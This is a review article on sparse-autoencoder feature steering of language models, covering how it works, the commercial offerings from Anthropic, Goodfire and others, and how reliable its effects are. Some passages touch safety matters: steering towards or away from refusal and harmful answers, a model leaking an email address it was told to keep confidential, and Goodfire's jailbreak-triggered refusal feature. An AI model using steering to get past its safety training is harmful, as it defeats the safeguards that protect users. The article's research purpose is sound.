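# Commercial feature steering of language models and whether it reliably changes their behaviour

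## How feature steering works

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by turning one of its internal concepts up or down while it runs, with no new training and no change to the prompt. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They found an internal signal that is strong when the model processes faulty computer code. When they set this signal to three times its highest recorded value and showed the model a correct program for adding two numbers, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist.

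When they forced the same signal far below zero and showed the model a program with a real typing mistake, the model printed the right sum, as if the mistake were absent. It is hard to generalise from demonstrations like this one or the public chatbot Golden Gate Claude, which fixated on a bridge. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) asked whether steering reliably changes a model's behaviour over many questions, rather than in a few chosen examples, and how much it impairs the model's other abilities. Most later work has pursued the same questions.

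### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, Lee (2024) explains that the model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that locates the token in an abstract space, much as latitude and longitude locate a town. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Lee compares the process to a running total, with each layer adding to the vector or subtracting from it and the next layer working from the new total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation. At the top of the stack, the model turns the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

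Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can stop it between two layers, change the activation, and let the remaining layers continue from the changed version. The difficulty is knowing which change corresponds to which concept, because individual numbers in the activation are a poor guide. Templeton and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, each a particular mixture of all the numbers. A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that the model represents more concepts than the activation has numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are right, someone has to recover the directions from the mixture.

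### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train separately on a finished language model's activations. They run a large body of text through the model, save the activation x for each token at one chosen layer, and train the SAE to rewrite x as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. It has an encoder and a decoder:

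z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, adds an offset b_enc, and applies a simple function f. The output z is a long list with one number per feature, and z_i is the strength of feature i on this token. The most common f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two popular alternatives. Top-K keeps only the K largest values, and JumpReLU keeps only values above a learned threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation using a matrix W_dec, whose column d_i is the direction of feature i. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset. The error, ε = x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture.

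Training minimises the sum of two penalties. In the version of Templeton and colleagues the quantity is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i ‖d_i‖

averaged over many tokens. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term punishes the use of many features at once, and the number λ sets the balance. The factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the feature's direction, closes a loophole: without it the SAE could shrink every z_i, lengthen every d_i to compensate, and escape the penalty while changing nothing.

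Their three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The error term contains the rest, up to 35%, which matters for steering. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Other SAEs are far smaller. The one used in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) had 24,576 features, of which exactly 32 could be active on a token.

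Training does not label the features, so labels are added afterwards, mostly by another language model. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which accompanied a steering demo by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the procedure. For each feature, the engineers collected passages that activate it, weakly as well as strongly, and asked Claude what the passages had in common. To grade a label, they had a model use it to tell a passage that activates the feature from one that does not. A stricter test compared the feature with those whose labels were most similar, offering one true passage among three distractors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) grades labels in a related way, by how well a second model can use them to predict the feature's activations.

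Testing a feature by hand shows more precisely what it responds to. Templeton and colleagues called theirs a code error feature only after checking that it was active on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme, inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and active on division by zero. Nobody can do that for millions of features, and the automatic labels have known weaknesses. Goodfire reported that many of the most influential features are active on punctuation and formatting tokens, so Claude tended to label them as being about those tokens and missed the information about context that the model stores there. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found the same bias towards single words in the public labels they used for *AXBENCH*, a large comparison of steering methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labels features from datasets in which the concepts are already marked, instead of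 using a language model.

Even with better labelling of this kind, training does not guarantee that a feature's label describes the effect of steering with it. The label summarises the texts on which the encoder gives a high value, while steering uses the decoder's direction to alter what comes next.

### Adding and clamping

Given a feature's direction d, there are two common ways to steer with it. Addition puts a fixed amount of the direction into the activation:

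x' = x + a·d

where a is the steering strength. A negative a pushes the other way.

Clamping holds the feature at a fixed value c, whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the reconstruction and the error, replace z_i with c in the reconstruction, put the untouched error back, and let the model continue. All the other features and the error cancel out of the sum, which leaves

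x' = x + (c − z_i)·d_i

Clamping is therefore addition with an amount that varies from token to token. Where the feature is inactive, z_i is zero and clamping to c is identical to adding c·d_i. Since any one feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, the two operations have the same effect over most ordinary text. Where the feature is already active, addition still adds c·d_i, while clamping adds only (c − z_i)·d_i. This overlap may be why Anthropic described its steering as "adding a constant" but referred readers for details to the earlier paper, which uses clamping. An operator can also clamp a feature to a negative value, which a ReLU encoder never produces. Goodfire did this to block a feature.

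O'Brien and colleagues treat the error term as optional. Without it, the model runs on the SAE's imperfect copy of the activation, so the activation changes even if the operator leaves every feature alone. Their SAE's copy was accurate enough that using it hardly changed the model's test scores. That may not hold for an SAE that misses a third of the variance, so it would be worth checking.

A small example shows the sizes involved. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and take

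x = (1, 2, 3), d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), z_i = 0.5

The direction d has length 1. (The encoder has its own weights and offset, so 0.5 need not equal the component of x along d, which here is 2.2.) Clamping the feature to 4 adds 3.5·d, or (2.1, 2.8, 0), and gives

x' = (3.1, 4.8, 3)

The third number doesn't change because d's third component is zero. But the push has length 3.5, and x has length √14, or about 3.74. One concept has received nearly as much weight as everything else the model had computed about that token, and the activation's direction has changed by about 26 degrees. Clamping the same feature to 40 gives (24.7, 33.6, 3), which is within about 4 degrees of d. Later layers would then receive almost the same vector for every token. Real models seem to fail in a similar way. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature to 100 times its highest recorded value, they typically got nonsense,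 such as one token repeated indefinitely.

### What the operator has to choose

Steering a model requires choosing a feature, a layer, a strength and a set of tokens, and there is no agreed method for choosing any of them.

The simplest way to find a feature is to search the labels. Goodfire added a gradient-based method, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the token the model was about to write and offers the top contributors as candidates. But it found that steering worked well with some features and had little or no effect with others that looked similar. O'Brien and colleagues did not use labels when they tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, and clamped each in turn on a sample of 250 prompts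 to see which raised the refusal rate most.

The choice of layer often depends on which layers have an SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the middle layer because they thought abstract concepts were likely to be found there. O'Brien and colleagues used layer 6 because their SAE reconstructed it far better than the other layers they tried. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) warn in *TopoSteer* that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all. They compute directions from examples and choose a layer by how widely the individual examples' differences are spread there.

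Strength is the choice that the toy example was about, and it is awkward because each study has its own scale.

| Study | Model and layer | Operation | Scale of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Clamping | Multiples of the feature's highest recorded activation, usually −10 to 10 |
| Goodfire | Llama-3-8B, layer 19 | Setting the feature's value | At most one times the highest recorded activation, up or down |
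| O'Brien and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini, layer 6 | Clamping | Raw activation, 10 or 12 in the main tests |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layers 10 and 20; Gemma-2-9B, layers 20 and 31 | Addition | 14 factors, each multiplied by the highest recorded activation |

A strength of "10" in one row is not comparable to a "10" in another. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature beyond any value it reaches without steering to get an interesting effect. They suspect that this is because several related features are normally active together when a concept appears, and they were steering only one. Anthropic later used the term "sweet spot" for the range of strengths that leaves test scores largely intact.

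According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), choosing a steering strength is still mostly guesswork. The study, which analyses directions computed from examples, suggests finding the largest strength before the output visibly breaks down. It then suggests searching below that strength for a value that brings in most of the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues used a similar approach, trying all 14 factors for each concept, picking the best on half of the test instructions, and reporting the result on the other half.

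The last choice is which tokens to steer. Templeton and colleagues steered every token, including those in the user's question. Anthropic later listed this as a limitation of its own tests, because it may change how the model processes the question as well as how it answers. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* steers only the tokens that the model generates. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) gives each token its own steering strength, set by imitating the changes that a written instruction causes in the activations.

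### Prompting, fine-tuning, steering vectors and probes

Prompting changes the text the model receives, while feature steering changes the model's activations directly. For example, a user who wants baseball in every answer can instruct the model to always mention it. This instruction indirectly alters the activations too, which is why *Steer Like the LLM* can treat prompting as a form of steering that differs from token to token.

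Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the permanent numbers it learned in training, by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while variants that need less compute, such as LoRA, train a small addition to them. Feature steering leaves the weights as they are, and an operator can switch it off for the next request. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* contrasts steering with fine-tuning and calls it a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change is precise in where it is applied, but its effect on behaviour may not be as precise.

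A steering vector is any direction that someone adds to activations to change behaviour, so a feature's direction counts as one. More often the term means a direction computed from labelled examples. The standard recipe, difference in means, takes a set of texts that express the concept and a set that do not, averages the activations over each, and subtracts:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations on the two sets. This requires examples, and someone must have thought of the concept beforehand. An SAE needs neither, though training one takes a great deal of computing.

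Templeton and colleagues informally compared feature steering on seven concepts with steering by vectors built from only one or two positive and negative examples. The vectors steered about as well as the features for two concepts, but only the features worked for the other five, which included sycophancy and code errors. All seven were cases in which feature steering had already succeeded, and they acknowledge that vectors built from more examples might do as well as features or better. They see the main value of features as revealing concepts that nobody had thought to specify.

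A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in an activation without changing the model's output. Wu and colleagues' linear probe multiplies the activation by a learned direction and converts the result into a probability that the concept is present. They also tested this direction as a steering vector, although detecting a concept is a different task from making the model express it.

### How researchers measure the result

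A test of steering has to show whether the intended change happened and whether anything else got worse. To check for unintended damage, researchers mostly use capability benchmarks, which are standard tests they run on the same model with and without steering. O'Brien and colleagues describe the two most common, MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law and history to the sciences. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 human-written school mathematics problems, for which the model has to show its working. Without steering, Phi-3 Mini answered 68.8% of the MMLU questions and 82.5% of the GSM8K problems correctly. These tests are now too easy for the best models, but that hardly matters here because researchers are measuring how far steering lowers a model's own score.

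The intended change is harder to score because it usually concerns free text, so most studies use a language model as the judge. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the judge gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it responds to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which a single low mark reduces more than it would an ordinary average. An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, while a fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

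*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses a more lenient judge. GPT-5.1 compares the steered text with the unsteered text on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no difference in how the two relate to the concept and 4 or more counts as a success. For example, an answer that mentions the concept but doesn't answer the user's question could pass this test and still get a zero from the judge in Wu and colleagues.

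## Who has offered feature steering to the public

Anthropic made the first public offer of feature steering in May 2024, when it put Golden Gate Claude on its chat website. This was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anyone could chat with it by clicking a bridge logo, but users could not change which feature was turned up or by how much.

The model brought the bridge into its answers to ordinary requests. According to Anthropic, it would advise a user with $10 to spend it on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the bridge. The programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model first suggested Golden Gate, for the bird's "striking orange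 color and beautiful suspension cables". It also gave him a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that involved pouring the chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination" and said pedestrians could still walk along it. Both answers to Willison kept roughly the right form, a name with a reason and a recipe with instructions, but the recipe was unusable.

Anthropic offered Golden Gate Claude for 24 hours as a research demonstration and warned that it might behave in jarring ways, so the model's failures as an assistant are not surprising.

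Anthropic also let some developers steer Claude through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. At a conference in June 2024, Albert (2024), Anthropic's head of developer relations, described in *What's new from Anthropic and what's next* a few beta testers who were using the API to find and clamp features, and hoped to open it to more developers. The company's sign-up form offered a subset of Claude's features, with documentation and example code. Anthropic asked testers to keep the API out of production systems and customer-facing apps, and not to use steering to get around Claude's ethical training. It could monitor their requests and end their access at any time and for any reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* reported these terms, but no general release seems to have followed.

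### Goodfire's preview and Ember

Goodfire, a startup founded in June 2024, released a preview on 25 September 2024 that let users choose which features to steer. It was a chat window for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it showed users which features had contributed most to the model's reply and let them turn those features up or down. Goodfire had trained the SAE on a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations, because SAEs trained on general web text produced interesting features that worked less well in a chat.

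Goodfire's engineers also noticed that similar-looking features had uneven effects and that adding a behaviour was easier than removing one. Their SAE often contained several near-copies of a feature, which they called echoes. Turning up one copy was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required turning down more than one. They suspected that later layers restore a single missing feature. The difficulty of removing behaviours is awkward for a commercial product because many customers will want to stop a model from doing something.

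More than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's API at a hackathon in November 2024, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's publication. Goodfire launched the API publicly as Ember on 23 December. It ran the models and the SAEs on its own servers, and customers could send requests to either Llama 3.1 8B or the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire called Ember the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Neuronpedia, a free platform for the same kind of research, dates its own interpretability API to March 2024 and calls it the world's first.

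During the closed beta, customers paid $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B model, according to Goodfire's *Trial Pricing*. Contrary Research later recorded prices of $0.35 and $1.90, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation.

Ember's main addition was Auto Steer. The user described the desired behaviour in a short prompt, and the software picked the features and set their strengths. Goodfire acknowledged that finding the right features at the right strength was a challenge in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

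Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) shows how much the effect of steering depended on its strength. In a simpler test, the engineers manually increased one pirate feature and asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 0.4, the answer included a little pirate speech, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many were wrong, with astronomical distances reduced to everyday magnitudes and given in nautical units. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, but Claude, which Goodfire used as the judge, still gave high scores because it was told to judge only whether the answer was coherent and sounded like a pirate. A customer who relied on such a score could have chosen a setting that made the answers inaccurate.

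Goodfire named three early users: the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which tests AI systems for weaknesses. It listed their uses without saying which company did what: raising scores on safety benchmarks, extracting scientific knowledge from specialised models, and studying how models handle personal data. At least one of the three used Ember to read features rather than change them. *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (Bissell, 2025) describes Rakuten using it to detect personal information in a chatbot. Haize Labs did steer, looking for features that would push a model towards or away from harmful answers. The customer list is therefore weak evidence of demand for steering itself.

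McGrath explained in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company had removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and that it also filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers could apply by email for the removed features. Goodfire had removed about 30% of the features in the 8B model's SAE and 3.5% in the 70B model's. These figures include dead features, which do nothing, so they do not show what share Goodfire considered harmful. Most of the harmful features involved graphic descriptions of crimes, which Goodfire traced to the chat data it had used for training.

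### A session with the API

Goodfire's November 2024 tutorial for the beta version shows the whole process with real outputs. It uses Llama-3-8B, but the later documentation for Llama 3.3 70B follows the same steps.

The user first installs Goodfire's Python package, enters a key and creates a "variant", which at this stage is simply the unmodified model. Next comes a search for features related to pirates. It returns five, in order of relevance. The first has the label "Pirate-related language and themes", the third "The model should roleplay as a pirate", and the fifth is about mentions of rum. The user takes the first and sets its strength with one line of code:

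`variant.set(picked_pirate_feature, 0.8, mode="nudge")`

Then the user writes, "Hello. How are you?" The variant answers "Ahoy, matey!", introduces itself as a "pirate-themed pirate" and says it has donated its ship. Goodfire advised users to try several features and talk to the variant each time, because steering, like prompting, "isn't yet an exact science".

The word "nudge" selects one of two modes. The other, "pin", is another name for clamping. According to Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality*, nudging biases the model towards the feature, "amplifying its activation where it's already present". Despite that description, nudging seems to be addition. "Hello. How are you?" has nothing to do with pirates, so amplification alone should have had little effect on the reply.

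The tutorial then finds features by comparing examples. The user supplies two replies to the same greeting, a standard offer of help and a joke about an alligator in a vest, and the software looks for features that are active on the joke but not on the offer. It ranks them using a short description of what the user wants. The top result is a feature for telling or offering to tell a joke. The third, "The user's turn to speak in a conversation", is irrelevant to joking and probably appears because the tutorial's author entered the joke as a message from the user. With only one pair of examples, the search cannot distinguish an accidental difference like this from the one the user cares about.

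In Goodfire's example, the model has its joke feature set to 0.5 and answers a question about the moon with a pun, a few facts and an apology for the puns. It also says the moon is about 2,000 miles away, which is close to the moon's diameter. The true distance is about 239,000 miles. Goodfire didn't show the unsteered model's answer, so the error may have nothing to do with steering.

Saving the variant takes one more line of code and a name, "This model got jokes". Goodfire's servers return an identification number, which anyone in the same organisation can use to load the variant later. The user loads it, asks about whales and gets whale puns. The saved object contains only the name of the base model and a list of edits, in this case one feature and the number 0.5. This makes a variant very easy to store and share, but using it requires a server that can run the model and apply the edits.

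Later in the tutorial, the user lowers three joke features to −0.4 and asks for a joke. The model replies cheerfully with a joke that has no punchline. Goodfire counted this as a success, and in a sense it was, but the steering made the model's jokes worse without preventing them. A business that wanted a serious assistant would probably have preferred a polite refusal.

Ember could also read how active a feature was and apply an edit only under a chosen condition. In one example, the pirate feature switched on only when a whale feature was active, so the model described squids in plain English and whales in pirate speech. Goodfire's *Quickstart* also describes a command that stops the answer when a chosen feature gets too strong.

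### What became of Ember

On 10 January 2025 Goodfire announced the release of the SAEs behind Ember, so customers could steer with them without using the company's servers. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B reads layer 19, where Goodfire reports an average of 91 active features per token. The one for Llama 3.3 70B reads layer 50, with a reported average of 121. Both are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under Meta's Llama licences.

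By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for interpretability and the two Llama models as an early application, but it continued to demonstrate steering. In his 2025 talk, Bissell, of Goodfire's technical staff, gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as he asked. He clicked on the word "confidential" in the model's earlier reply, found a feature for sensitive information, and raised it by about 60%. This time the model refused. The demonstration shows how a developer might look for the cause of a failure, but it tested only one request, and the model might still have leaked the address if he had asked differently.

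In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its research posts that the SAE demo and the API "have been deprecated". The notice doesn't show exactly when they stopped working, since deprecated services sometimes still run, but Goodfire was no longer offering steering to the public. Its head of product, Myra Deng, said that steering with its first API had worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning. The company has since moved on to Silico, a platform for designing and debugging models.

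### Steering a trillion-parameter model

In the same month, Goodfire staff demonstrated steering on Kimi K2, a far larger model than any Ember had offered. Kimi K2 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), roughly 14 times as many as Llama 3.3 70B. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Deng and Bissell, includes a recording of the demonstration.

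In one window, Bissell told Kimi that a large codebase was slow, probably because of a bug, and asked it to investigate. While the model was working, he used a second window to turn up feature 43205, which Goodfire had found to make Kimi write in Gen-Z slang. After a short delay, slang appeared in both the model's reasoning and its answers, and Kimi described the code as "massive for real" and "actually wild". It kept calling tools, the external programs it needed to search the code. Bissell took this as a sign that the feature had changed only its demeanour. He mentioned other features that made the model more concise or affected which programming languages it used.

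He called the software "a pretty hacky demo" that someone had put together hastily for a presentation, and "pretty fragile behind the scenes". Kimi could still call tools while steered, which is interesting because steering could easily have disrupted the exact syntax that tool calls require. But this is a weak test of its abilities, and nobody checked during the demonstration whether Kimi found the bug or searched as well as it would have without the slang. One of the hosts, Vibhu Sapra, also wondered how changing a model's behaviour in real time would be useful in practice.

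Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) describes the engineering behind the SAE, which Goodfire trained on Kimi K2 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering. The team needed activations from 3 billion tokens of text, about half the length of the English Wikipedia. Collecting them at 100 tokens a second would have taken about a year. The engineers modified software that normally serves models to customers and reached 14,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight graphics processors. With ten such machines, the job would take about six hours. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. A small company can evidently collect data on this scale, but Goodfire did not turn the demonstration into a service, and anyone who wanted to repeat it would need at least eight high-end processors just to run the model.

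### Neuronpedia's free steering page

Neuronpedia, which has outlasted Ember, lets anyone steer a model from a web browser. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the open-source platform, and donors including Anthropic and Open Philanthropy fund it. It hosts features from many research groups, and model developers now supply some too. Google DeepMind contributed Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, and Alibaba contributed Qwen Scope.

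Neuronpedia's *Steering* works much like an Ember session but requires no code. The user picks a model, searches for features by label, and sets the strength of each with a slider. A message then goes to a normal and a steered copy of the model, and the two replies appear side by side. The user can fix the random seed to make an output repeatable and share the chat through a link. The side-by-side display is an advantage over Goodfire's tutorial, where the reader cannot tell whether the unsteered model would have made the same mistake about the moon.

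There are three methods of steering. In the earlier example, suppose the activation x has a component of 2.2 along the direction d, and the user sets the strength to 2.

- Simple addition, the default, adds 2 to the component and makes it 4.2.
- Orthogonal decomposition multiplies the component by 2, which makes it 4.4, and leaves the rest of the activation alone.
- A projection cap sets a maximum of 2, so the component falls from 2.2 to 2.

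All three use the same number on the same slider, but the third weakens the concept in this case. Multiplication also can't introduce an absent concept, as addition can, because a component of zero stays at zero.

Choosing a steering strength is as hard on Neuronpedia as anywhere else. dlouapre tried to build an Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude, and used Neuronpedia to steer Llama 3.1 8B with the one clear Eiffel Tower feature found at layer 15. Low strengths mostly had no visible effect and higher ones quickly produced repetitive gibberish, which left only a narrow useful range.

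Programmers can send up to 240 steering requests an hour through Neuronpedia's API, which is enough for exploring, but a busy customer service chatbot would exceed it within minutes. Neuronpedia says it has also supported steering Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE since 22 November 2025, so the features that Ember's customers paid to use are still available there for free.

### Other companies, and vectors made from examples

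On 23 February 2026, shortly after Goodfire withdrew, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model whose developers built concepts into it during training instead of looking for them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes about 33,000 concepts that people had named in advance and about 100,000 more that the model learned without such labels. Users can turn a concept up or down while the model writes. The company published the weights and code, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. However, Steerling-8B is a base model, which continues a text and has not been further trained to follow instructions as a chatbot has.

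Some smaller companies have offered related products. Contrary Research reports that Tilde released Sieve, a set of tools for controlling models with SAEs, a week before Ember, and later shifted to infrastructure for training such tools. Another startup, Wisent, computes steering vectors from contrasting examples, so its customers have no catalogue of features to browse. Ember's search by example also started from examples, but used them to choose features from a catalogue rather than to compute a new direction.

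Steer, a playground built by the finance software company Ramp, also uses vectors. Ramp Labs computed each one from about 70 pairs of contrasting texts. The team began with Qwen 2.5 7B but found it unstable. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) reports that they moved to Google's Gemma 3 27B-IT and tried 1,280 configurations to choose the layers and strengths. That much testing suggests that operators still face difficult choices when they use vectors. It is unclear whether Steer is still open to the public.

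*Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) has a free demo on Neuronpedia that caps the activations of Llama 3.3 70B along a single direction. The cap is meant to keep the model in its usual role as an assistant during conversations that might draw it away, such as those about tax fraud or a user's isolation. Visitors can compare the capped model with the ordinary one.

Mentat, an API from the startup CTGT, is harder to classify. Cyril (2025) announced it in *Launch HN* on 9 December 2025 as a way to control models through "feature-level intervention", together with a system for verifying answers. In the discussion under the announcement, posted by cgorlla, a reader pointed out that CTGT also offered its controls for closed models such as Claude, although editing features requires access to a model's activations. An outside company does not normally have this access, so at least that part of the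 product must work in some other way. CTGT still describes its technology as a product of interpretability research in its Y Combinator profile (*CTGT*), but a customer would need more detail to know whether Mentat steers features.

Developers willing to write code can steer models without these companies. The teaching notebook *Model Steering* uses two open toolkits: nnsight, which gives access to a model's activations while it runs, and SAE Lens, which loads SAEs that other people have trained. Both work with features and vectors, on any supported model whose weights the user can download.

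The options still open to the public are mostly free, but none is a paid, hosted service of the kind that Ember was.

| Offer | What the user steers | Models | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's steering page and API | SAE features, or vectors the user uploads | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and others | Free, with up to 240 requests an hour |
| Goodfire's published SAEs | SAE features | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Free download under Meta's licences; the user runs the model |
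| Steerling-8B | Concepts built in during training | Steerling-8B only | Open weights and code; the user runs the model |
| nnsight and SAE Lens | SAE features or vectors | Many open models | Free software; the user runs the model |
| Assistant Axis demo | One fixed vector, with a cap | Llama 3.3 70B | Free web demo |

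## The case for steering as a product

Goodfire published its fullest argument for buying feature steering, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, on 20 November 2024, a month before it launched Ember. In it, Eric Ho answered engineers who kept asking how steering differed from prompting and fine-tuning. Ho started from the claim that developers can't open up a trained model to find and fix a fault, as they can with ordinary software. They can only reword the prompt or collect more training data, then check whether the fault has gone.

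As Bissell later described it, a developer edits the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) because the model doesn't follow an instruction, then reruns the tests and finds that the model now doesn't follow a different one. Ho suggested that if a prompt works by activating the right features, a developer could set those features directly instead of rewording the prompt.

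### What steering might offer a customer

Ho argued that prompting often forces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to ask for concise answers, while steering lets a developer choose how concise they should be by adjusting a feature's strength. Length is a poor example, because a developer can easily ask for 50 words or two sentences in a prompt. The argument is stronger for qualities like formality, where it's hard to put "30% more" into words. But a finely adjustable number gives fine control only if the model responds smoothly, and in Goodfire's pirate test the style changed almost all at once.

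He also imagined a company with ten groups of customers, each wanting a different level of brevity and technical detail. It could keep one prompt and ten sets of numbers instead of ten prompts, or give users sliders to set their own preferences. Numbers are easier to compare and adjust than paragraphs of instructions. But the company would still have ten versions to test, and features may have different effects when combined.

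Steering also requires no training data from the customer. Fine-tuning takes skill, time and a carefully chosen dataset, from which the model may learn accidental patterns. Changing a feature is as quick as trying a new prompt, and Ho called it "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". He had noticed that customers preferred to improve their prompts and move quickly to newer models rather than invest in fine-tuning. Moving to newer models is a problem for steering too, because a feature belongs to an SAE trained on one model. A customer who changes models can usually keep a prompt with some editing, but has to wait for someone to train and label a new SAE, and then find the right features and strengths again.

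The most distinctive offer was conditional steering, which switches a feature on only when another is active. Ho's example was a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the customer is angry. In Ember, a developer could set a threshold for the trigger, join several triggers with "and" or "or", or describe the condition in plain English and have the software build it. Goodfire advised customers to test their conditions thoroughly. A prompt can contain the same rule about angry customers, but the rule is then present in every conversation, and applying it at the right time depends on the model. With a threshold, the steering stays off when customers are calm, provided the feature detects anger reliably.

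Bissell demonstrated a trigger of this kind by asking which drinks go well with pizza. When the model began to discuss soft drinks, a feature for beverages and brands became active, and the software inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola, which the model then did. Bissell guessed that it would otherwise have suggested a generic cola, but he didn't run the model without the instruction. The software used the feature to decide when to add a prompt, so the demonstration supports monitoring features more than steering with them.

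Ho conceded that steering adds no new knowledge and that companies wanting to teach a model new facts should fine-tune it. He also expected developers who steer to keep writing careful system prompts, so a customer needs to know what steering adds to a good prompt. Goodfire reported no comparison between steering and prompting for any of the three demonstrations it used to promote steering. Two later papers by outside researchers did compare them. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tested summaries, and *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested Ember's Auto Steer.

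### Shorter answers

To illustrate gradual control, Ho charted the mean length of a model's answers at different strengths of steering for conciseness. Goodfire reported nothing else about this test. It gave no results for a model simply told to be brief, and it didn't check whether the shorter answers were still correct.

Mean length is a poor measure of whether an answer is usefully concise. It falls when the model leaves out padding, but also when it leaves out half of what the user needed. Broken outputs can also distort it. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which measured the length of models' reasoning, counted failed outputs separately and took the median length of the rest, because steering towards verbosity can cause more failures and the failed outputs can be unusually long.

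Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used a steering vector, not an SAE feature, to make the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B spend less time rechecking its work, and measured both accuracy and output length. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, the model generated 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On 500 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, token use fell by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size. With steering at full strength, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems.

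A chart of mean length alone would have shown the savings but not the loss of accuracy. Still, these results are encouraging for the sellers, since a customer that knows its questions are easy could cut its bill substantially and lose very little accuracy.

### Refusing jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. At Ember's launch, Goodfire described a model that turned up its own refusal feature when it detected jailbreak patterns. The company claimed that this drastically increased the model's robustness "without affecting performance, latency or cost".

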